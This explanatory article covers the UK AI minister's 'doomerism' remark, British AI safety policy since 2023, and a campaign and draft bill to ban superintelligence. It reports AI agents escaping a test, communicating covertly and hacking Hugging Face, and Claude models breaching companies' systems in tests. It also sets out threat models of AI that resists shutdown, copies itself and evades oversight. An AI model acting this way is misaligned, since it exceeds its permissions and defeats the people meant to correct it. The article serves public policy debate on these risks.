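# The UK AI minister's complaint of too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster

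## The minister's remark and its background

Kanishka Narayan, the United Kingdom's minister for artificial intelligence (AI), complained that there was too much "doomerism" about the technology in Westminster. PoliticsHome, a news site that covers British politics, reported the complaint on 1 October 2026 in *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). In a one-sentence summary, the site reported that the minister had said the government must find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Only those two slang words are in quotation marks in the headline and summary. The rest is paraphrase, so little should be inferred from its exact wording.

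Even this short version of the remark contains two claims. The first is the factual claim that too many people in British politics take the gloomiest view of AI. The second is the policy claim that the government should steer between that view and its opposite. A person can accept one without the other. Someone might think the gloom is overdone and still want a strict law as insurance, or might want moderate policy while doubting that gloom was ever common.

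A few weeks before the PoliticsHome story, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, had also resigned with a public warning. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) credits his resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public notice. Narayan himself said at the Labour Party's conference in Liverpool that when people in AI companies are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported this three days before the PoliticsHome story. Two months later, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026), he suggested that he was worried about extinction himself.

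### The vocabulary

"Doomerism" is a usually disparaging word for the belief, held by "doomers", that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. People who are not AI enthusiasts also use the word as a put-down. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), for example, is an interview with Cory Doctorow, a writer who denies that AI's dominance is inevitable and wants people to fight back.

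The label "doomer" conflates how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty and wants a law to guard against it is not a doomer by the definition above, because they do not think catastrophe is likely, but they may still be called one in political debate. Something close to this happened to a prime minister in 2023, as the history below describes.

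Boomerism, Narayan's word for the opposite of doomerism, means enthusiasm for AI that plays down its risks and is unrelated to the baby-boom generation. Westminster, the London district where Parliament sits, is shorthand for Parliament and the national government, together with the advisers, journalists and campaigners around them. A complaint about Westminster can therefore cover people outside government as well as ministers.

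Superintelligence means AI that would surpass humans at almost all intellectual tasks. It remains hypothetical, and UK law has no settled definition of it. Many fears about it concern loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Breese quotes Coxon's narrower claim that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

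### Narayan and his office

Narayan had more experience of the technology business than most ministers in such a post. He moved from Bihar, in India, to Cardiff at the age of 12. In *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, an autumn 2025 interview, he told Crowther that he had been the only child in his school without a laptop and had relied on public library computers. He won a scholarship to Eton, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and became a civil servant. In 2016 he left for the investment bank Lazard, then took a business degree at Stanford and worked in venture capital, while also serving as Labour's head of technology policy. In July 2024 he won the Welsh seat of Vale of Glamorgan by 4,216 votes, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* records, and became the first MP from an ethnic minority for a Welsh constituency. On 7 September 2025 he joined the government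 as a junior minister responsible for AI and online safety.

His views at that point were mixed, which fits the later remark. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile from his first weeks in the job, described him as "certainly not a 'doomer' himself" but said he knew the arguments about AI safety and took them seriously. His head of office had been a fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and, as the profile disclosed, Transformer's main funder. In late 2024, as a backbencher, he had told a meeting of researchers and executives that the debate about catastrophic risks and nearer, smaller ones should run "in a 'yes, and' way" rather than as a choice between the two.

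Narayan himself, though, emphasised getting people to use AI. He told Crowther that Britain's best chance was to become "the world's best adoption nation", and that this would depend on public trust, which was low. In a poll that the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos had just published, 39 per cent of UK adults saw AI as a risk for the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Narayan said he wanted to move the discussion from whether people were for or against AI to what they would give up and gain in particular uses, such as diagnosing Parkinson's disease. He therefore has a practical reason to dislike gloom, since frightened people will not adopt the technology, but that does not make him wrong about Westminster.

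Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, as Green reported in *Live updates as Prime Minister Andy Burnham appoints his Cabinet* (2026). He promoted Narayan the same day. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Narayan as Minister of State for AI, a post he holds jointly in two departments, with the right to attend cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that runs the government. No previous AI minister had attended cabinet. Narayan called the invitation a sign of Burnham's "deep commitment to AI's importance", according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026).

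The minister was promoted when the department he had worked in was abolished. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024, had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Burnham moved its work on science and innovation to an enlarged business department, digital services and online safety to the culture department, and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gave the reason that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and belongs wherever it can have the most direct effect. Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, and pointed out that the AI minister now answered to two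 departments and had no united one behind him.

How much power this left Narayan is debatable. He attends cabinet without being a full member, and Dods Political Intelligence notes that more senior ministers in both departments keep control of spending and priorities. He leads a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, but Patrick Vallance, the former science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. So when Narayan said what "the government must" do, he had a seat at cabinet but no budget of his own to carry it out.

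According to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, he is responsible in the business department for AI policy, data infrastructure and semiconductors, the AI Growth Zones and the spread of AI through the economy. In the Cabinet Office he is responsible for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable models for dangers. His job more or less requires a middle ground between boomerism and doomerism, because he has to promote AI to the country and also oversee the scientists who look for what might go wrong with it.

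### Earlier rounds of the complaint

Ministers had been making versions of this complaint for three years. The most prominent British expression of the alarm they were reacting to was Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with weapons, terrorism and crime, then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through superintelligence. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

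Sunak hedged all of this heavily. He said that people need not lose sleep over it, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had a duty to respond, because the consequences would be incredibly serious however unlikely they were, and because many of the biggest developers of AI were themselves giving the warning. He promised research instead of regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute, the first in the world, to examine and test new kinds of AI for everything from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". He said that until then the only people testing the safety of AI had been the organisations developing it.

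The same day, Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for Sunak because of the speech, even though Sunak had called the extreme case unlikely. Experts in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected instead that the government was still focusing too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harm that AI was already doing.

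Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister for AI in Sunak's government, made a milder protest that week. He said the technology was not all "doom and gloom" in an interview reported in PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. He wanted narrow rules based on "measurable, observable evidence", and he compared the public's anxiety about AI with the earlier fight over genetically modified crops. He said Britain had greatly limited those foods out of fear, and twenty years later they had turned out much safer than everybody had thought.

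The reasoning behind the comparison is that fear can also do harm, and that a country can suffer this harm needlessly. The comparison holds only if AI resembles the crops, and Camrose granted that there were real risks to deal with. A few days later Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary and Camrose's superior, put more emphasis on the risks. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she admitted that nobody could be sure if, how or when some of the dangers would materialise, but still concluded that the greatest risk of all was to do nothing.

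On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met for the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre Sunak had chosen as the venue. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories, including the United States and China, accepted that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration is much calmer than the speech Sunak had given a week earlier, and it mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, both of which he had raised.

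Labour changed the emphasis after winning the general election of July 2024. On 13 January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025) opens with the story of a prison officer whom doctors had treated for a stroke with the help of AI. In its announcement the UK government (2025) described the plan as "a marked move from the previous government's approach". It also complained that "blockers" had controlled the public discourse for too long and stood in the way of growth, according to Global Government Forum's *UK prime minister reveals plan for AI to 'turbocharge every single element'*. Starmer still promised to carry on the Conservatives' effort to make Britain a centre of AI safety, according to Holyrood, a magazine on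 Scottish politics.

A month later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name was meant to reflect a focus on security risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. Kyle (2025) gave the same account ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

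Accounts differed on how much had changed. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called the shift significant and said the government had set the institute up partly to study how humanity might lose control of a superintelligence. The examples in the UK government's announcement did not include that danger. But Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, ministers had changed how they talked about the institute more than they had changed the work its scientists did. The wording mattered to ministers, since the announcement also linked public confidence in AI to faster adoption and economic growth.

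In March 2025, Feryal Clark, Narayan's predecessor as AI minister, accused the Conservatives of having spent "far too much time talking about doomsday scenarios", according to UKTN's *UK AI minister blasts Tories for tech fear mongering*. Clark said that newspaper front pages had carried "the scariest stuff" and too little about how people were really using AI, which had turned the public against it. Clark credited the Conservatives with founding the institute but objected that they had highlighted only hypothetical outcomes.

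The charge was not quite fair to Sunak, who had spent much of his speech on eye scans, dementia drugs and clean energy. It was also convenient, because the people it blamed had lost office. Narayan, speaking after more than two years of Labour government, could hardly blame the Conservatives for the mood in Westminster. Some of the worries were also no longer hypothetical. According to Breese, by early October 2026 there were reports that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had conducted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

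## The minister's case for a middle ground

Narayan did not treat these dangers as hypothetical either. Between July and September 2026 he answered questions about them from MPs, from reporters and at his party's conference, and his answers were gloomier than the PoliticsHome headline suggests. No single answer contains his whole case, but together they support an argument along these lines:

1. Some of the people who build frontier AI are very worried about it, and a government has to take their warnings seriously.
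2. The risks that matter most today are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions. These risks have grown.
3. Getting from there to human extinction takes several more steps, and hard ones. Extinction is therefore unlikely, but it would be so terrible that the government should still study how it could come about.
4. Britain cannot stop foreign developers from releasing dangerous models.
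5. It can test models early, strengthen its defences and work for an international agreement.
6. A new law is worth passing only if it would protect the public better than the present arrangements do, and it is not clear that it would.

The conclusion is that the government should act on the risks of AI without building its whole policy around extinction. Narayan made the first two points, and the claim about hard steps in the third, in his answers to Ahmed at the Labour conference. Most of the rest comes from evidence he gave to MPs on 8 July, when he was still a junior minister. The order of the steps and the links between them are a reconstruction.

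### The risks he put first

Ahmed had asked about Coxon's warning, which had 175 million views on X. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 per cent. Narayan replied that a minister has to take such worry seriously. That position is easy to defend, because researchers at these companies see the models before anybody else does. But he took the warnings as a reason to look into the danger and did not adopt the estimates that came with them. In July he had called the existential scenario "pretty low-probability". Few people would describe a one-in-ten chance that way, so he must think Hubinger's estimate is much too high.

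The minister said he was "much more focused on risks today". He listed a lasting rise in the threat of cyberattack, the spread of tools that increase "biochemical risk", and cases "where models go beyond what humans have asked them to do".

Recent events gave him grounds for at least two of these worries. According to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, he had already said that British businesses "should be worried" about the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to find flaws in IT systems. In AISI's tests, Mythos had been the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

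Some models had exceeded their instructions. In July, several OpenAI agents broke out of a test, communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter to Narayan of 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah described the incident and asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Sandle reported for Reuters.

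Narayan did not go further because he thought the "logical loops" between such incidents and an existential threat were "quite significant and severe". He did not list them, but a plausible list would be that a model pursues something its makers did not want, that it is capable enough to act on this in the world, that people fail to notice or correct it, that every other defence fails too, and that the result is extinction rather than a lesser disaster. If each of these five steps had an even chance and they were independent, all five would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. The argument's strength is that a chain of steps can be improbable even when no single step is, but the steps may not be independent. A model capable enough to do serious damage may also be better at escaping notice, which would make the true probability higher than this multiplication suggests. Judging how hard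 the steps are requires evidence, which Narayan did not give Ahmed.

In July Charlie Maynard, an MP, confronted Narayan with *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report by Narayan's own department, AISI and outside experts. It warned of "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that this was one scenario among several and an improbable one, but that he took it very seriously because the impact would be so high. Sunak had reasoned the same way in 2023.

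### Why he preferred defences to a bill

Maynard's main complaint was that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model before release, which leaves Britain dependent on American goodwill. Narayan answered that legislation mattered less than the outcome he wanted, which was for Britain to be about the best place in the world at checking models before release. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States got early access to models by law. Britain already had early access through AISI to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and he said no other country outside the United States did.

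He put this down to "state capacity", meaning the skill the government had built up by working with the companies. He said none of them was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, which is questionable for Google DeepMind, whose head office is in London. He implied that a British law would have little power over the companies and might damage a relationship that works. He asked why the government would switch to another mechanism, though he did not rule out putting the arrangement into law at some point.

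Maynard thought the access was more limited than it sounded. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail, but he also called Britain's access to the models "very tenuous". He therefore wanted to avoid disturbing the arrangement, though access that tenuous is an equally good reason for Britain not to depend on it.

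Narayan's case for stronger defences starts from the limits of testing. Developers in China, beyond the reach of British law, were releasing very capable models openly. Even if Britain could somehow hold back an American model, similar ones would spread. He told the Business and Trade Committee that people could no longer "simply control and box up" these risks and had to prepare for "resilience and hardness" instead. As part of this, AISI passed what it learned to the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they could protect critical infrastructure.

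Defences of this kind, such as a well-protected hospital network, are useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence, though Narayan did not make this point. They would be less reassuring against a system that could outwit the people who built them.

The international part of the plan is the least developed. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Narayan told Ahmed that the government wanted to bring countries together then and help shape the "architecture of principles" that might result. Burnham had told the United Nations the week before that the leading AI companies were a "multiplier of risk" and that Britain could act as an honest broker. But most of those companies are American, and the White House had reportedly warned G20 members against new global rules. An international agreement could apply to developers that British law cannot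 reach, but only if their home governments sign it.

Narayan did not rule out a law. He told Sandle in August that Britain would look at regulation if the "right mechanism" later changed, and that he cared about outcomes and was not "obsessing only with the mechanism".

On 16 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had questioned Narayan in July, wrote to him to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, but had set out the approach in an article in The Times, a copy of which he enclosed. He told Byrne that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. He said the government would continue examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and would keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

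He was blunter in an interview at the Politico Pub during the Labour conference. According to Breese, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. One lawyer she consulted called that claim overstated.

In August Narayan said he would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped being enough to protect the public. By late September he was saying that "testing is good but clearly insufficient", which appears to meet that condition. He could answer that testing should be supplemented with defences rather than required by statute, since a law that compelled companies to submit their models would only produce more testing. That is a fair reply to a bill about access to models, but it does not address the case for a law that would stop some models from being built at all.

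### What was constant and what was new

Narayan's first debate in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, was about AI safety and took place on 10 December 2025. Most of his speech, recorded in *AI Safety* (Narayan, 2025), was consistent with what he said the following summer. He wanted to balance growth and safety. He praised AISI, which had by then tested more than 30 frontier models, and said its findings had helped companies strengthen their safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

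Narayan would say only that the government did "not speculate on legislation" and would keep Parliament informed about any consultation. He argued that the law should deal with "the vast majority" of AI at the point of use. An employer who uses AI to choose job candidates, for example, must already obey equality law, whoever built the model. Sarah Russell, an MP and equality lawyer, interrupted to say that she knew of no British cases about the kind of algorithmic bias she had in mind, and doubted that the present rules would produce any. Narayan offered to look at any gaps she could point to.

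The minister did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control in the speech. A week earlier, however, he had said in a written answer to an MP, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that there was much debate about superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking), but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously".

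Narayan also placed himself between two extremes well before he used the slang for them. At the July hearing, Byrne cited a Financial Times report that Burnham's team was worried about "unfettered tech boosterism" on the American model. Narayan would not comment on the incoming prime minister's plans. He said his own approach was to put most effort into spreading the use of AI and the rest into invention in a few areas where Britain was strong, such as drug discovery. When Byrne summed this up as a bit of both, Narayan insisted it was "not a hedge".

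Narayan told The Sunday Times that he was not too optimistic either. According to Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* (2026), he said he could not promise workers an easy transition, but that institutions and regulation could reduce the disruption, as they did in the industrial revolution.

After December, his position changed mostly in emphasis. By July he was willing to say how likely he thought an existential disaster was, and he had shifted his focus from the safety of individual uses of AI to the resilience of the whole country. His remark to Ahmed that testing was insufficient was less of a change than it seemed, because he had told MPs in July that the country could not "simply rely on assessing models". At that point, though, he described loss of control mainly as something AISI studied. In September, after the incidents at OpenAI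 and Anthropic, he listed models that exceed their instructions among his own concerns and said the risks had "only grown". The G20 plan was also new.

### What alarm might cost

Narayan's answers about existential risk don't explain what harm too much alarm does, so the harm has to be inferred from his other remarks. The most direct inference is that alarm could hold back the use of AI by lowering public trust. Narayan hoped Britain would lead the world in using AI, and he thought public distrust could prevent this. He told Crowther that the whole effort "stands or falls" on whether the government could "win the argument and the storytelling" as well as deliver results. In the Tony Blair Institute's poll, 38 per cent of people said that a lack of trust would be a barrier to adoption. The inference assumes that talk of extinction lowers trust, which Narayan did not say.

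A calmer debate in Westminster may not do much to increase trust. People have other reasons for distrust, including the American companies that hold large public contracts. Crowther also cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, in which 72 per cent of the public said that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. A law might therefore build trust sooner than a change of tone would.

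Alarm could also reduce Britain's influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reported that Narayan warned in July that nations had only "a narrow window" in which to shape AI before it shaped them. He told The Sunday Times that Britain had "basically sat out the tech revolution" of the past 15 years, which had made it more dependent on the United States. He told MPs that the same failure limited what Britain could now do about dangerous models, because the companies that made them had grown up elsewhere. If so, a country too frightened to build AI would have less say over how safe it is. He did not put it that way, but it would explain why he included "a scale of investment in AI" in his answer when Maynard asked for a proportionate response to existential risk.

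### How the headline fits

In July, the minister told MPs that the risks of advanced AI were "the single most important set of risks for our country" and that he wanted AI to be central to public conversation. He had said "clearly insufficient" only days before the PoliticsHome headline. Even on jobs, he told The Sunday Times that people were "right to be worried". These statements are hard to square with the impression a quick reader would get from the headline, that he thought people in Westminster worried too much about AI.

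His statements are more consistent if doomerism means believing that a catastrophe is likely, rather than worrying in general. A person can think that cyberattacks are getting worse and the country is badly prepared for them, and still think that extinction is very unlikely and takes up too much of the debate.

Narayan may also have disliked the demands of people alarmed about AI. He had told the Business and Trade Committee that stopping the models was hardly a practical option, and that he wanted a public conversation about "understanding, mitigating and adapting, rather than simply containing". The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham in September wanted containment in its strictest form. The PoliticsHome summary names nobody, so it is unclear whether he had them in mind.

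## The case for alarm and for a ban on superintelligence

Three days before the MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of concentrating on beating each other. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted him as saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

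Coxon's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and uses each gain to make the next. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported that he expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. If the improvement were fast, people would have little time to notice and correct a fault.

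The post had 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before without such an effect. Part of the difference may be that Coxon lost money by leaving Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had left two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing left to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the suspicion that talk of dangerously powerful AI is a form of advertising, and it is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

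In his most quoted sentence, Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability, and "could" covers any chance above zero. Hubinger gave a figure of more than 10 per cent, which International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a personal estimate of the chance that a future superintelligence could kill all humans. There are no past cases to check such a figure against.

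Hubinger's estimate does not make him a doomer in the strict sense, but it is enough to justify drastic measures for anyone who accepts it. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Some people in the industry are gloomier. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". His statement supported the American bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed on 23 September (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

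### The letter and ControlAI

The letter to Burnham is dated 11 September, and Robert Booth of the Guardian first reported it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists some of the signatories, including 15 former ministers; Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service; and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. Liberal Democrats and Scottish nationalists also signed.

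They asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill, which would ban building superintelligence in Britain, and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They wanted "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat.

The letter came out of a much older campaign, though its timing makes it look like a response to Coxon. ControlAI, the non-profit that published the letter, had been recruiting politicians since December 2024. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Sobel had also announced over the summer that he would introduce his bill in September.

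lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives a detailed account of the group's methods. It comes from a friendly source. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, an organisation that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The praise therefore deserves a discount, but the figures are specific. About three members of staff wrote to politicians they did not know, asked for a meeting, briefed them on the risk of extinction and invited them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, one of them with the prime minister's office, and 125 politicians had signed, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. Almost half of those who came to a meeting uncommitted ended up signing. Members of the public sent more than 10,000 emails through the group's website tools,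 which produced perhaps five to ten signatures, so the briefings did most of the work.

The statement is milder than the bill. It says that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Labour promised in its manifesto. A politician could sign it without wanting a ban. The supporters listed in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* even include Viscount Camrose, the former minister who said in 2023 that AI was not all "doom and gloom". The letter of 11 September is therefore a better guide to support for a ban than the longer list of 125.

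ControlAI also helped its supporters use parliamentary procedure. On 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on an international moratorium by thanking the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). In March, Sobel proposed what he called a "kill switch", an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment is separate from the proposed ban, although some headlines conflated the two.

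Whether ControlAI's lobbying counts as heavy depends on whose lobbying it is compared with. lgonza found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. The group worked mostly on backbenchers and peers, who can draw attention to a subject but cannot set government policy.

### What the bill would do

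Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September, the day of Coxon's post, under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the speech in its article *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel said superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, and could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. If someone built it in Britain, he said, the country would have "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that nobody commanded. He applied the Brexit campaign's slogan, "take back control", to machines.

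ControlAI wrote the text with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Pinsent Masons reports the same definition and main provisions in the bill that Sobel introduced.

Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The American bill also covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Under the British definition, a court would not have to measure intelligence. But the definition also covers a superintelligence that obeys its owner perfectly, because a system only has to be capable of overpowering the authorities.

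A definition like this is hard to apply before the system exists, and by then a ban would be too late. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources** (clause 4) are the measurable inputs to building such a system. The government would have to include computing power from specialised AI chips.
- **Skills** (clause 5) are abilities that suggest a model is getting close. The four compulsory ones are attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, each with little or no human direction.
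- **Accelerants** (clause 6) are technical goals that would bring superintelligence much nearer. The compulsory one is automated AI research, which was Coxon's chief worry.

Clause 7 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligent system intentionally, to help someone do so, or to recklessly risk doing either. Neither good intentions nor a company's voluntary safety code is a defence to the intentional offence. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk if someone's work has materially improved one of the precursor skills. Clause 9 bans deploying or operating a superintelligence, and clause 11 applies these rules to the Crown, so the government could not build one either.

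The monitoring in clause 12 resembles the rules that make banks watch for money laundering. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much they use and, if known, what they use it for. Suppliers of any size would have to report a suspected offence. Clause 13 requires the government to set precautions for developers, such as filtering training data so that models do not learn the precursor skills. Clause 14 bans work on accelerants outright.

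| Conduct | Clauses | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence | 7, 9, 17 | Life imprisonment; for a company, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Intentionally automating AI research | 14, 18 | The same |
| Ignoring the precautions for developers | 13, 20 | A fine, at a level the government would set |
| Hiding information, obstructing inspectors or disobeying an official order | 19, 25–30 | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

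After a conviction for the most serious offences, a court would also have to confiscate the model, its code and the hardware, and normally have them destroyed. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting the company watch (clause 25). The government could suspend an activity that it reasonably believed broke the law and might contribute to a superintelligence (clause 26). In an emergency, it could do so for up to six months at a time even if nobody had broken the law (clause 29). Other clauses protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents. Clause 36 gives these powers to the home secretary, who is responsible for policing and security, not the AI minister.

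ControlAI's campaign page calls for a "surgical" AI bill, but this draft is less precise than that. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so prosecutions would mostly concern precursors, and present-day models already have some of the precursor skills. Mythos, for example, had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. On a plain reading of clause 7, a developer in Britain who set out to make a model materially better at such attacks would be helping to develop superintelligence, and could go to prison for life. The skill of acquiring money is broader still, and might cover an agent that runs a profitable online shop and spends the proceeds. The ban on automated research is narrower than it looks, because it does not apply where a person has approved the plans before each important stage. The draft also has at least one clear error, since clause 20 sets a penalty for an offence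 under clause 13(7), which creates no offence.

Sobel's bill was unlikely to become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills without government support usually have little chance, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. The second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills wait behind others on such Fridays, and if time runs out before the debate, a single objection stops them. Sobel needed help from the government, which had already refused it.

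### The argument for prohibiting it first

The campaigners' reasoning starts from ignorance. Sobel told the Commons that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". People inside the industry concede something similar: OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Anthropic's own alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.)

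Before introducing the bill, Sobel had made a bolder claim in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence by methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists". That does not follow from nobody knowing how to control one now, since somebody might find out. He also cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI *yet*. Irving's view supports waiting until the control problem is solved. The draft bill has no such end point, so Parliament would have to change the law before anyone could build even a system that scientists had shown to be safe.

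Ignorance would matter less if the companies were willing to wait, but Coxon and Sobel both say the companies are racing each other. A company that stops alone gives up its lead without removing the danger, so even worried managers have a reason to carry on. The campaigners therefore have little faith in voluntary promises and want a law that binds every competitor at once.

Supporters of a ban want it in advance because they believe a failure could be permanent. Governments usually learn to regulate from accidents, as when investigators find the cause of an air crash and the rules change. But they might not get a second attempt with a system that resists shutdown and copies itself. Sobel described the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face as an "early warning shot", and said there might not be many more.

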